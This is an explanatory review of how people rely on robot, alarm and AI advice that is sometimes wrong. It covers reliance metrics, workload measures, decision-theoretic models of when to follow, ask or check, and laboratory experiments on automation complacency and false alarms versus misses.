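# How people rely on robot and AI advice that is sometimes wrong: error rates, effort and task performance

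## What reliance, error rate and workload mean, and how they are measured

People take advice from machines such as collision alarms, navigation aids, diagnostic software, robots and chatbots, almost all of which are sometimes wrong. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems) have long measured how people cope with these errors. For example, someone looking for a lost object can search alone or ask a robot where it is. The robot might be right 97% of the time or only half the time. The searcher has to decide whether to ask and, after asking, whether to go straight to the spot or look around first.

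An adviser is any robot, alarm, decision aid or AI system that gives a person a recommendation or an answer. Its error rate is the share of its recommendations that are wrong, 3% for the better robot here and 50% for the worse one, and its reliability is one minus the error rate. Both numbers are hard to interpret without the person's unaided accuracy, which is how often that person is right on the same task alone. A robot that is right half the time is no better than guessing when an object is in one of two drawers, but it is ten times as accurate as guessing when there are twenty.

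Reliance means acting on the adviser's output, here by going where the robot points. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right and would have helped, or never asking for it. Both labels apply to single decisions and can be assigned only once the right answer is known. Someone who always follows the 97% robot over-relies about three times in a hundred, but this may still be the best policy available. Whether it is depends on the error rate, the person's accuracy without advice, and the time or effort needed to check whether the advice is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the AI and separates it from discrimination, the ability to tell an adviser's right answers from its wrong ones. Many of the measurement problems below come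 from mixing the two.

In earlier research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underutilization, which they attributed largely to false alarms. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits. Misuse and disuse correspond only loosely to over-reliance and under-reliance as defined here. For example, a crew that stops watching its instruments is misusing the system even though it accepted no particular recommendation.

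### The two-step design

To find out whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. In the two-step design, the person therefore answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists had used this method for years to study advice between people before Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) adapted it to AI advisers in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. It is now close to standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 had people answer before they saw the advice.

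In the four informative outcomes, the person's first answer differs from the advice and one of the two is right. The outcomes' names follow *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025).

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance |
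| wrong | right | wrong | incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues turn the counts into two rates:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

RAIR is the share of useful corrections that the person accepted, and RSR is the share of misleading advice that the person resisted. Someone who always switched when the adviser was right and never when it was wrong would score 1 on both.

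Some studies leave out cases where the person's first answer already matches the advice. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all "fake", nobody can tell whether the person relied on the adviser or ignored it. If the first answer and the advice were both wrong and the final answer is right, the person did not get it from the adviser. Other studies include these cases. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis take what that paper calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final answer. They therefore count a person as over-relying even if that person had chosen the same wrong answer before hearing it from the adviser. Reliance rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

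Leaving out cases where the person and adviser agree also leaves little data when the adviser is accurate. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time, the adviser is right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, the person will be right and the adviser wrong in fewer than three of every 100 cases, and RSR is calculated only from those cases. Researchers therefore often show participants more wrong advice than the system would really give.

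In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged online whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier that was 86% accurate. About half of them also saw the words that had most influenced the classifier. The researchers picked the 16 reviews so that the advice was right on eight and wrong on eight, which meant participants faced an error rate of 50% rather than 14%. Participants were not told the correct answers during those 16 reviews.

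Without the highlighted words, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. It could also mean that people mostly kept their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. People who had been wrong switched to right advice 29.6% of the time, and people who had been right switched to wrong advice almost as often, 28.1% of the time. With the highlighted words, these rates were 38.9% and 30.6%. That gap is wider, but the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

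The choice of denominator also matters, especially when comparing advisers with different error rates. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the number of switches to wrong advice by all initial disagreements, including those where the adviser was right. Suppose a person disagrees with an adviser 40 times on a yes-or-no task and switches to half of the wrong advice. Over-reliance by this formula is 25% (10 out of 40) if the adviser is wrong in 20 of those cases, but 5% (2 out of 40) if it is wrong in 4. One minus RSR is 50% in both cases, because the person follows the same share of the wrong advice.

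The two-step design has limitations. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in much real work people don't record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and that people may anchor on their first answer once they have committed to it. Anchoring would make them look more self-reliant than they are at work. The design also gives everyone advice, so researchers cannot tell who would have asked for it. It also requires a task with a known right answer, which many questions people ask chatbots do not have.

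### Why agreement rates mislead

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person agrees with the adviser, and 8 of the 22 studies in the 2026 review report it. For example, suppose Ana and Ben each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an adviser that is right on 75 of them, and each agrees with the adviser 75 times.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
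|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Ben | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

Ana has perfect discrimination. Ben accepts every wrong answer and would have done as well by tossing a coin. Their agreement rates are identical.

Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general case for yes-or-no tasks. If *R* is the adviser's reliability and *A* is the agreement rate, both in percent, and *A* lies between 100 − *R* and *R*, then final accuracy can fall anywhere from *R* + *A* − 100 to 100 − *R* + *A*. With both at 75, the range is 50% to 100%, which is the gap between Ben and Ana. At those same rates, a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and so agrees with 75% of each, can expect to get 62.5% right. With both at 70, the range is 40% to 100%.

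That last person could raise their accuracy to the adviser's 75% by agreeing every time, without learning anything about when the adviser fails. So when a new feature makes people more accurate, they may be following an above-chance adviser more often rather than getting better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows why it helps to score responses to right and wrong advice separately. In that 2026 experiment, adding written explanations raised a combined score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

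Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" to mean agreeing with the adviser more often overall than the adviser is right. By that definition, Ben does not over-rely, even though he accepted wrong advice 25 times. The case-by-case sense is more useful for questions about error rates because it counts those 25 acceptances.

### Why trust questionnaires cannot stand in for behaviour

Many studies ask people how much they trust an adviser, which is easier than staging wrong advice. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses another common definition, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Under both definitions, trust is a state of mind, unlike reliance, which an observer can count.

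Lee and See describe several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about the adviser shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer and colleagues mention a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option. Trust is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, as Schoeffer and colleagues put it.

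Questionnaire answers only partly match behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-rated reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = .425, so the ratings account for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The mismatch was starker in the hotel-review experiment. Average trust was almost the same without the highlighted words (4.45 on a seven-point scale) as with them (4.40), but RAIR differed by nine percentage points, an effect of the highlighting that would not have shown up in the questionnaire alone.

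Some questionnaires cover future behaviour instead of trust. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to use a system for later tasks. This is closer to behaviour than trust is, but it is still a statement of intent. However it is worded, a rating of the adviser as a whole also cannot show which pieces of advice a person accepted, which is what defines over-reliance and under-reliance.

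### Measuring workload

Mental workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and memory. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from ratings, task performance or bodily signals.

The best-known measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also weight the six scales, and the score is the weighted average. According to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), many researchers skip the weights and report the "raw" score. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies and judged the index easy to use and reliably sensitive to experimental changes. The HRI Scale Database's entry, *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025),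 gives it only 38% on a checklist of good practice in building questionnaires, though the checklist assesses how the index was developed more than how well it works. The index's main weakness is that people usually fill it in after the task, so it records their overall impression but doesn't show when demand peaked.

A second task avoids this. The person taps a rhythm or responds to a signal while doing the main job, and the worse they do at the second task, the more capacity the main job must be using. Esmaeili Bijarsari (2021), in *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations*, counts continuous measurement as the method's strength but finds a clear lack of standardization across studies. *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* notes that the second task is also intrusive and adds its own load. Making the second task very easy doesn't solve this, because a simple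 button press may show little or no change in effort, according to research described in *A Clinical Paradigm for Listening Effort Assessment in Middle-Aged Listeners*.

Researchers can measure response time without a questionnaire. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (2026) treats slower work as a possible sign of higher load. When people are given advice, though, a slow answer may come from overload or from careful checking, and people may answer quickly only because they accepted the advice without reading it. Pupils widen with mental effort, and an eye tracker can measure them many times a second, but they also react to light, so a brighter screen can hide the effect.

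These instruments do not always give the same result, so a study's finding about workload can depend on which one it uses. In *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), 24 people steered a robot arm along a ten-second path while tapping a rhythm from memory. The robot's controller supplied either 0 to 20% or 60 to 80% of the steering. Workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire were clearly lower when the controller did more (p < .001), but tapping errors and the eye tracker's pupil measure showed no clear effect. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a small change in either.

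## Theory: when following, asking and checking pay at a given error rate

Someone deciding whether to rely on an adviser doesn't know the right answer, so they can only choose a policy that works well on average. Most of the models below assume the person knows the adviser's error rate, their own accuracy without advice, and the effort and losses involved. People usually have to guess these values, and some of the models also show how much a bad guess worsens the outcome.

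### Following advice

Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question with unaided accuracy *p*, the adviser has error rate *e*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The adviser is right and the person wrong with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*), and the reverse happens with probability *ep*. Given a disagreement, the chance that the adviser is right is therefore

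(1 − *e*)(1 − *p*) ÷ [(1 − *e*)(1 − *p*) + *ep*]

When a person who is right 65% of the time disagrees with an adviser who is wrong 25% of the time, the chance that the adviser is right is 0.2625 ÷ 0.425, or about 62%. The person should switch to the adviser's answer unless they have a particular reason to feel sure about this question. The chance would rise to 95% if the adviser's error rate were 3%, but at an error rate of 50% it would be only 35%, and the person should keep their own answer.

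When the two disagree, the person should follow the adviser if its accuracy, 1 − *e*, is greater than their own, *p*, because it is then more likely to be right. This rule holds even if their errors are not independent. Questions that both answer correctly add equally to both accuracies, so the more accurate one must be right in more of the disagreements. The 62% figure does depend on independence. At the same two accuracies, it could be as low as 58%, if the two are never wrong on the same question, or as high as 100%, if the person is wrong whenever the adviser is.

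On 400 such questions, the person and the adviser disagree on 170. The adviser is right on 105 of these and the person on 65. Someone who always follows the adviser gets 300 questions right, compared with 260 alone. If they can't tell which answers are wrong, no other policy does better. But under the two-step design from the previous section, this person counts as over-reliant in all 65 cases where the adviser was wrong and their first answer was right. Their relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of misleading advice they resisted, is zero. Studies that use only the advice and the final answer count all 100 of the adviser's errors as over-reliance.

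People often have some way of telling when to follow advice. Suppose a person knows that 200 of the questions are easy for them, and they get 80% of these right, while the other 200 are hard, and they get 50% right. The adviser is wrong on 25% of each. The best policy is to keep their own answer on the easy questions and follow the adviser on the hard ones, which gives 310 right answers. This policy still replaces 25 of the person's right answers with wrong ones and rejects 30 useful corrections. It scores 71% on relative AI reliance (RAIR), the share of useful corrections accepted, and 62% on relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of right answers kept when the advice is wrong. Scoring 100% on both would require information that the person does not have.

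*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, offers a way to separate a bad policy of this kind from bad luck. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question, the person's first answer and the advice, then picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the adviser or always ignoring it. In the example, the baseline gets 300 answers right and the ideal decision-maker gets 310, so combining the person and the adviser can add at most 10 right answers.

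A person can fall short of the benchmark in two ways. Reliance loss comes from following the adviser too often or too rarely. It is the gap between the benchmark and the best score anyone could get while following the adviser exactly as often as this person does. Discrimination loss is the rest of the shortfall, and comes from following the adviser on the wrong questions. The person who always follows loses 10 right answers, all through reliance. Someone who follows the adviser in 100 of the 170 disagreements, the ideal number, but chooses them at random gets about 284 right on average. That is a loss of 26, all through discrimination. On average, this person accepts 38 pieces of misleading advice, compared with 65 for the constant follower, so a count of over-reliance would rank the random follower higher despite their lower score.

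The distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explaining the advice had not improved results, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. In the re-analysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. This estimate depends on a generous benchmark. No simple formula gives the probability that an adviser is right on a new question, so Guo and colleagues let their ideal decision-maker learn from the same answers they used to score it. They report that a more conservative benchmark led to the same conclusions.

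### Moving the threshold for "yes"

Sorting questions into easy and hard is a crude way to use one's own impression, which can range from faint to overwhelming. Signal detection theory instead places the evidence for a signal, such as a shadow on an X-ray, along a single scale, as *Beyond detection rate* (2025) explains. The observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. A lower threshold catches more real signals but also produces more false alarms.

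Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where an automated monitor alerts a human one. The question is how the alert should change the person's threshold. In the "contingent criterion" model of Robinson and Sorkin (1985), the person uses a low threshold when the alarm sounds and a high one when it is silent.

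Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Let *H* be the share of real signals that set off the alarm and *F* the share of non-signals that do. An alarm multiplies the odds that a signal is present by *H* ÷ *F*, and silence multiplies them by (1 − *H*) ÷ (1 − *F*). If the alarm is wrong on 25% of signals and 25% of non-signals, an alarm triples the odds. If signals and non-signals are also equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person should answer "yes" after an alarm unless their own evidence favors "no" by more than three to one. An alarm that is equally likely to sound with or without a signal should not move the threshold.

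The best policy can involve accepting most false alarms. With the two best thresholds, the person who is right 65% of the time alone should answer "yes" to 96% of real signals that set off the alarm and to 85% of the false alarms, assuming their evidence is normally distributed. This makes them 76% accurate, only one point better than always following the alarm, because their own evidence is rarely clear enough to justify overruling it.

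When faults are rare, most of an alarm's warnings can be false even if its overall error rate is low. Suppose one case in 100 is a real fault, and the alarm catches 95% of faults but also sounds in 5% of the other cases. Its error rate is 5%, but 84% of its warnings are false, while only about one in 1,900 of the cases where it stays silent is a fault. Whether it is reasonable to ignore the warnings depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a needless response. If a missed fault does 20 times as much harm, responding is better whenever the chance of a fault is above one in 21, or about 5%. After a warning the chance is 16%, so the person should respond unless their own evidence clearly suggests there is no fault.

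These calculations assume that, for a given true state, the alarm's errors are independent of the person's. If both work from the same blurry image, the alarm adds less information than the formula implies, and the threshold should usually move less. Researchers use models of this kind as benchmarks for human performance. For example, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compares people who have an automated aid with models that range from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient in how they combine the aid's information with the person's own.

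### Asking or searching

So far the advice has been free and already in front of the person. Someone looking for a lost object has to decide whether to ask at all. Let searching alone take *s* minutes. Asking takes *a* minutes, including the walk to the right place if the answer is correct. If it is wrong, the searcher notices that the object isn't there, having wasted *w* minutes, and then has to search anyway. The expected time when asking is

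*a* + *e*(*s* + *w*)

and asking beats searching when this is less than *s*, that is, when

*e* < (*s* − *a*) ÷ (*s* + *w*)

If a search takes six minutes, asking takes one and a wrong answer wastes three, the break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 9, or about 56%. Asking a robot that is wrong 3% of the time cuts the expected time from 6 minutes to 1.27. If the robot is wrong half the time, asking still saves half a minute on average, but the task is equally likely to take one minute or ten. Someone who has to leave in eight minutes would therefore do better to search alone, which takes six.

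The break-even error rate, near one half in this example, depends on how long asking and searching take and how much time a wrong answer wastes. If asking took four minutes instead of one, the rate would fall to 22%. If asking took as long as searching, it would never save time. If a wrong answer wasted 14 minutes, perhaps by sending the searcher to another building, the rate would fall to 25%. A low error rate is therefore no reason to ask if the search is quick, and a high one can be tolerable if errors waste little time.

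People who are wrong about the robot's error rate may also stay wrong. A searcher who wrongly thinks the rate is above the break-even point doesn't ask, so they never see the answers that would correct the belief. But someone who thinks the robot is better than it is keeps asking and finds out, if the errors are noticeable.

An empty drawer is easy to notice. But someone who asks which of two similar medicine boxes is theirs may act on a wrong answer without ever finding out. Suppose a share *u* of wrong answers goes unnoticed, and each of these later costs *c* minutes to put right. The break-even rate becomes

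(*s* − *a*) ÷ [(1 − *u*)(*s* + *w*) + *uc*]

The rate falls from 56% to 26% if one in five wrong answers goes unnoticed and each unnoticed one wastes an hour. It falls to 8% if all wrong answers go unnoticed, and to about 4% if one in five goes unnoticed but each wastes ten hours.

This still assumes that the person's own search never fails. Suppose 5% of searches also end in an unnoticed mistake that again wastes an hour. Searching then takes an average of nine minutes instead of six, including the time lost to mistakes. When one in five wrong answers goes unnoticed, this raises the break-even rate from 26% to 37%.

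If a study measures only time on the task, unnoticed errors also make asking look better than it is. With the robot that is wrong half the time, a searcher who notices every error takes 5.5 minutes on average, while one who notices none takes one minute.

### How long to check

Checking is a middle course between acting on an answer and working it out from scratch. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how much of it is worthwhile, using a formula from naval search theory of the 1940s. A worker receives a draft from an AI system that contains an error with probability *e*, and checks it for *V* minutes. If there is an error, it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average to find, and the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

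1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

The worker's chance of finding a remaining error in the next minute doesn't depend on how long they have already looked. Repairing an error they find takes *R* minutes. If they miss it, someone loses *c* minutes later, where *c* is larger than *R*, and often that person is not the worker.

Each extra minute of checking costs one minute. In return, the first minute has a chance of roughly *e* ÷ κ of finding an error, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if the error rate is above

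κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and causes a loss of 600 minutes if it gets through. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. A worker who knows that the error rate is lower should use the draft unchecked. Above the threshold, each extra minute of checking is worth less than the last, because the worker has probably already found any error. The best time to stop is after κ × ln(*e* ÷ threshold) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to the same example.

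| Error rate of drafts | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Finished work with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 min | 1.7% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 28% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

Checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in the error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes until checking is no longer worthwhile. As drafts improve from 50% wrong to 1% wrong, the finished work gets no better (last column), because the worker checks less and this cancels out the improvement. Quality rises only once the error rate drops below the threshold.

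If the AI system makes errors easier to find by linking each figure to its source, and this halves κ, checking a draft from a system that is wrong 10% of the time takes 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3. The share of finished work with an error also drops to 0.42%.

Over-trust makes work faster but less accurate. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong but the worker believes only 1% are. They check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and let through errors in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. They save about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors turn this into a net loss equivalent to 33.5 minutes. In general, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still checks a little loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) per draft. Overestimating the error rate does less harm. A worker who believes it is ten times higher than it is loses only seven minutes per draft.

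Someone would have to check an adviser's work many times to establish that it no longer needs checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, they would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

Lijo presents a model and has no data on people. The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, that there are no false alarms, and that the worker minimises total expected minutes, including other people's. It also assumes that the worker decides in advance how long to check and keeps checking for that long even after finding an error. The exact formulas depend on several of these assumptions. If errors become easier or harder to find as checking goes on, checking time no longer follows the logarithm and the error rate of finished work is no longer constant. If the worker stops at the first error, the finished work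 gets slightly worse as the drafts improve, with errors in 0.60% of it when 30% of drafts are wrong and 0.84% when 2% are. The prediction about over-trust is more robust, because Lijo proves that, however the chance of finding an error changes during checking, someone who underestimates the error rate never checks more or lets fewer errors through than someone who knows the true rate.

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer that could make up to nine lookups to check a financial brief. As predicted, the reviewer made more lookups on average when Lijo gave it a higher error rate. But it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, whereas the model predicts gradual change. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were wrong but 30% actually were, wrong figures remained in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The reviewer's instructions specified how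 much each lookup and each missed error counted against it. People rarely know this, so the result may not apply to them. A later section covers experiments on how people respond to the effort of checking.

The least realistic assumption may be the one about whose minutes count. If a missed error wastes 600 minutes but only 60 of them are the worker's, the worker's threshold for checking is 10% instead of 0.85%, and drafts that are wrong 9% of the time go out unchecked. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict between worker and employer. The worker can do the task by hand, give it to the AI and accept the result, or give it to the AI and check the result. The employer judges the outcome and usually has more at stake in it than the worker.

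In this model, a small change in the worker's ability or the AI's accuracy can switch the worker's best choice between always delegating and never delegating. This is because, for a given amount of checking, the benefit of handing over the task is a fixed sum, either positive or negative. Suppose, as in the paper's main example, that the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and that the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker. If the worker is too poor at spotting AI errors to bother checking, handing over the task loses 10% of 14, or 1.4 units. A worker for whom avoiding the effort is worth only one unit therefore does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss falls to 0.7 units, so the same worker hands the task over, and accuracy drops from 75% to 70%.

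In Huang and colleagues' delegation model, a better AI can make the result worse because it can draw people away from more accurate manual work. This cannot happen in Lijo's basic model if the worker knows the error rate, because the worker always starts from an AI draft. Over-trust has a similar effect in both models. When workers in the delegation model overestimate the AI, more of them hand over tasks they should have kept, and quality falls for more of them.

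Huang and colleagues show how to fit their model to data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician got every label right in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 when using the AI, but took about a third less time with the AI. This is consistent with rational over-delegation, but a difference of two cases is too small to test that explanation, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration.

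### Why a better adviser can lower or raise effort

Economists studied a related problem before chatbots became common. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider an organisation that must choose among projects whose value nobody knows at first. An AI system identifies the organisation's best project with probability *E*. An employee can also try to find out which projects are good, and is more likely to do so with more effort.

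If the AI has the final say, the employee's findings matter only when the AI comes up with nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. As *E* rises, effort is more often wasted, so the employee makes less of it. If the employee has the final say, their findings always matter, but they can fall back on the AI's choice if they find nothing. The more they like that choice, the more tempting this is. Suppose it is worth half as much to them as their own favourite, and the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, as in the paper. When *E* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the employee's chance of finding the good projects drops from 40% to 20% under AI authority, and from 70% to 60% under their own. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as falling asleep at the wheel. A later section covers a field experiment that tests for this effect in recruiters.

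The lost effort can outweigh the AI's contribution. With the AI in charge and the employee's and organisation's interests fully aligned, the chance that the AI, the employee or both find the best project is *E* + (1 − *E*)². This is 100% with no AI, 75% when *E* is 0.5, and 100% again when the AI is perfect, so the organisation would be better off with no AI than with a mediocre one. The example is extreme because the employee always succeeds alone and reduces effort one for one as the AI improves. If effort responds less strongly, a better AI always helps.

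*E* also differs from reliability as defined here. When the AI fails in the basic model, it makes no recommendation, so the employee never has to judge whether a recommendation is wrong. In an extension, the AI sometimes recommends a worse project. If the employee has the final say, they then work harder because the fallback is less attractive. The organisation may prefer an AI whose choices the employee dislikes, which the paper calls "antagonistic AI".

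A good adviser can also lead people to put in more effort, as Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt show in *Human and Machine*. They model people who choose how much attention to give a decision, when attention takes effort. The machine gives them accurate but sometimes incomplete information that takes no effort to get. In the model, this information always improves overall accuracy, although it can increase one type of error, such as false positives. The machine can increase effort when people are under the most strain, for instance from time pressure or multitasking.

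Suppose 20% of a doctor's patients have a disease, and the doctor is so rushed that a closer look is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is between 27% and 73%. Because 20% is below that range, the doctor examines nobody closely, assumes everyone is healthy, and is right 80% of the time. If a machine then correctly clears half of the patients, the chance of disease among the rest rises to 40%, and a closer look becomes worthwhile. Given the effort the model assumes a closer look takes, the doctor reaches 73% accuracy on these patients and about 87% overall. Without the closer look, accuracy would have stayed at 80%, because "healthy" is still the best guess at 40%. A doctor with plenty of time would have examined everyone closely without the machine, and can now skip the half it clears.

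Whether effort falls or rises depends on what the advice leaves for the person to do. In Athey and colleagues' model, the AI does either the whole job or none of it, and the person's work is a backup, whereas in Boyacı and colleagues' model, the machine does part of the job and can make the rest worth doing. Reading the advice also takes effort. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that an informative prediction takes more attention than an uninformative one, so a simpler, less informative output can sometimes serve people better.

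The result that machine input always improves accuracy depends on how simple the decision is. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that free advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy, and the person chooses how much more information to gather. Their measure of quality leaves out the person's effort, so a person may still be better off overall when quality falls.

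With three states, advice can do harm. In the paper's example, a treatment helps severely ill patients a great deal and mildly ill patients a little, but injures those with a third condition, who make up 60% of the total. Without advice, the doctor runs tests before deciding. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to stop testing, even though the tests would have led to better treatment. Chen and colleagues also show that wherever such harm is possible, steadily more informative advice can first make decisions worse and then make them better. A moderate improvement in advice may lead people to stop gathering information themselves, yet not be enough to replace what they would have found.

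## Laboratory experiments with alarms and decision aids of fixed reliability

The models in the previous section give the best policy for someone who knows an adviser's error rate. Researchers test what people do in practice by giving them an aid whose reliability is set in advance and counting how many of its mistakes they catch. Many early experiments imitated a cockpit, where automation monitors the instruments and the pilot has to step in when it fails.

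### Automation that misses faults

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator. In one of their two experiments, people simultaneously kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised a routine that monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. The researchers wanted to know how many malfunctions people would catch when the routine missed them.

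*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a 24-person version. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. For some people, the routine's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) or 9 of them (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was about 72% in both the constant and the variable condition.

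When the routine's reliability varied, people caught far more of the malfunctions it missed. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate under constant reliability stayed low. The difference was significant in every block except the first. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, people who were used to constant reliability improved but still did worse than the others.

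Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this. They argued that people who use a system that always behaves the same way form a view of it early and stop checking it, which they called complacency. Complacency seems to depend on having other work to do. In the 1993 experiment where watching the gauges was the only job, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. So they could see the malfunctions, but when they had other jobs to do, they attended to those instead.

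Surprisingly, constant reliability of 87.5% and 56.25% led to no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the level doesn't matter, because there were probably only about six people at each level, and those with the 87.5% reliable routine had only two misses to catch per block.

The level of reliability did matter in a study of more reliable systems, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007). In two experiments, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and watched several displays for failures. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse with experience and on more complex displays. One test had a single automation failure over three sessions, which is closer to real equipment than seven failures every ten minutes.

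Bailey (2004) appears to report the same experiments in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, and adds that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. Trust may have led them to look less often, but people who look less often also see fewer failures, which would give them more reason to trust it.

Watching less can be reasonable, since under Lijo's model of checking, people should check less when errors are rare. To call an operator complacent, a researcher would need to know how often that operator should have looked, given the other work. It is harder to defend the people whose automated routine missed seven malfunctions in every block this way, since they apparently watched no more closely than those whose routine missed two.

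### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

The simulator's routine could miss a malfunction but never reported one that wasn't there. Many real alarms make both kinds of error, and people can respond to each kind separately. Alarm researchers, following Meyer, therefore distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in this narrower sense, means carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent, without checking for faults.

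Two alarms with the same error rate can require opposite responses from their users. For example, each might make 1,000 checks, 50 of which involve a real fault, and be wrong 40 times.

| | All 40 errors are false alarms | All 40 errors are misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4% | 4% |
| Number of warnings | 90 | 10 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 56% | 100% |
| Chance of a fault when silent | 0% | 4% |

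Someone with the false-alarm-prone system can relax while it is silent but may want to check the instruments before acting on a warning. Someone with the miss-prone system should act on every warning and keep watching the instruments between warnings, because silence lowers the chance of a fault only from 5% to 4%. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

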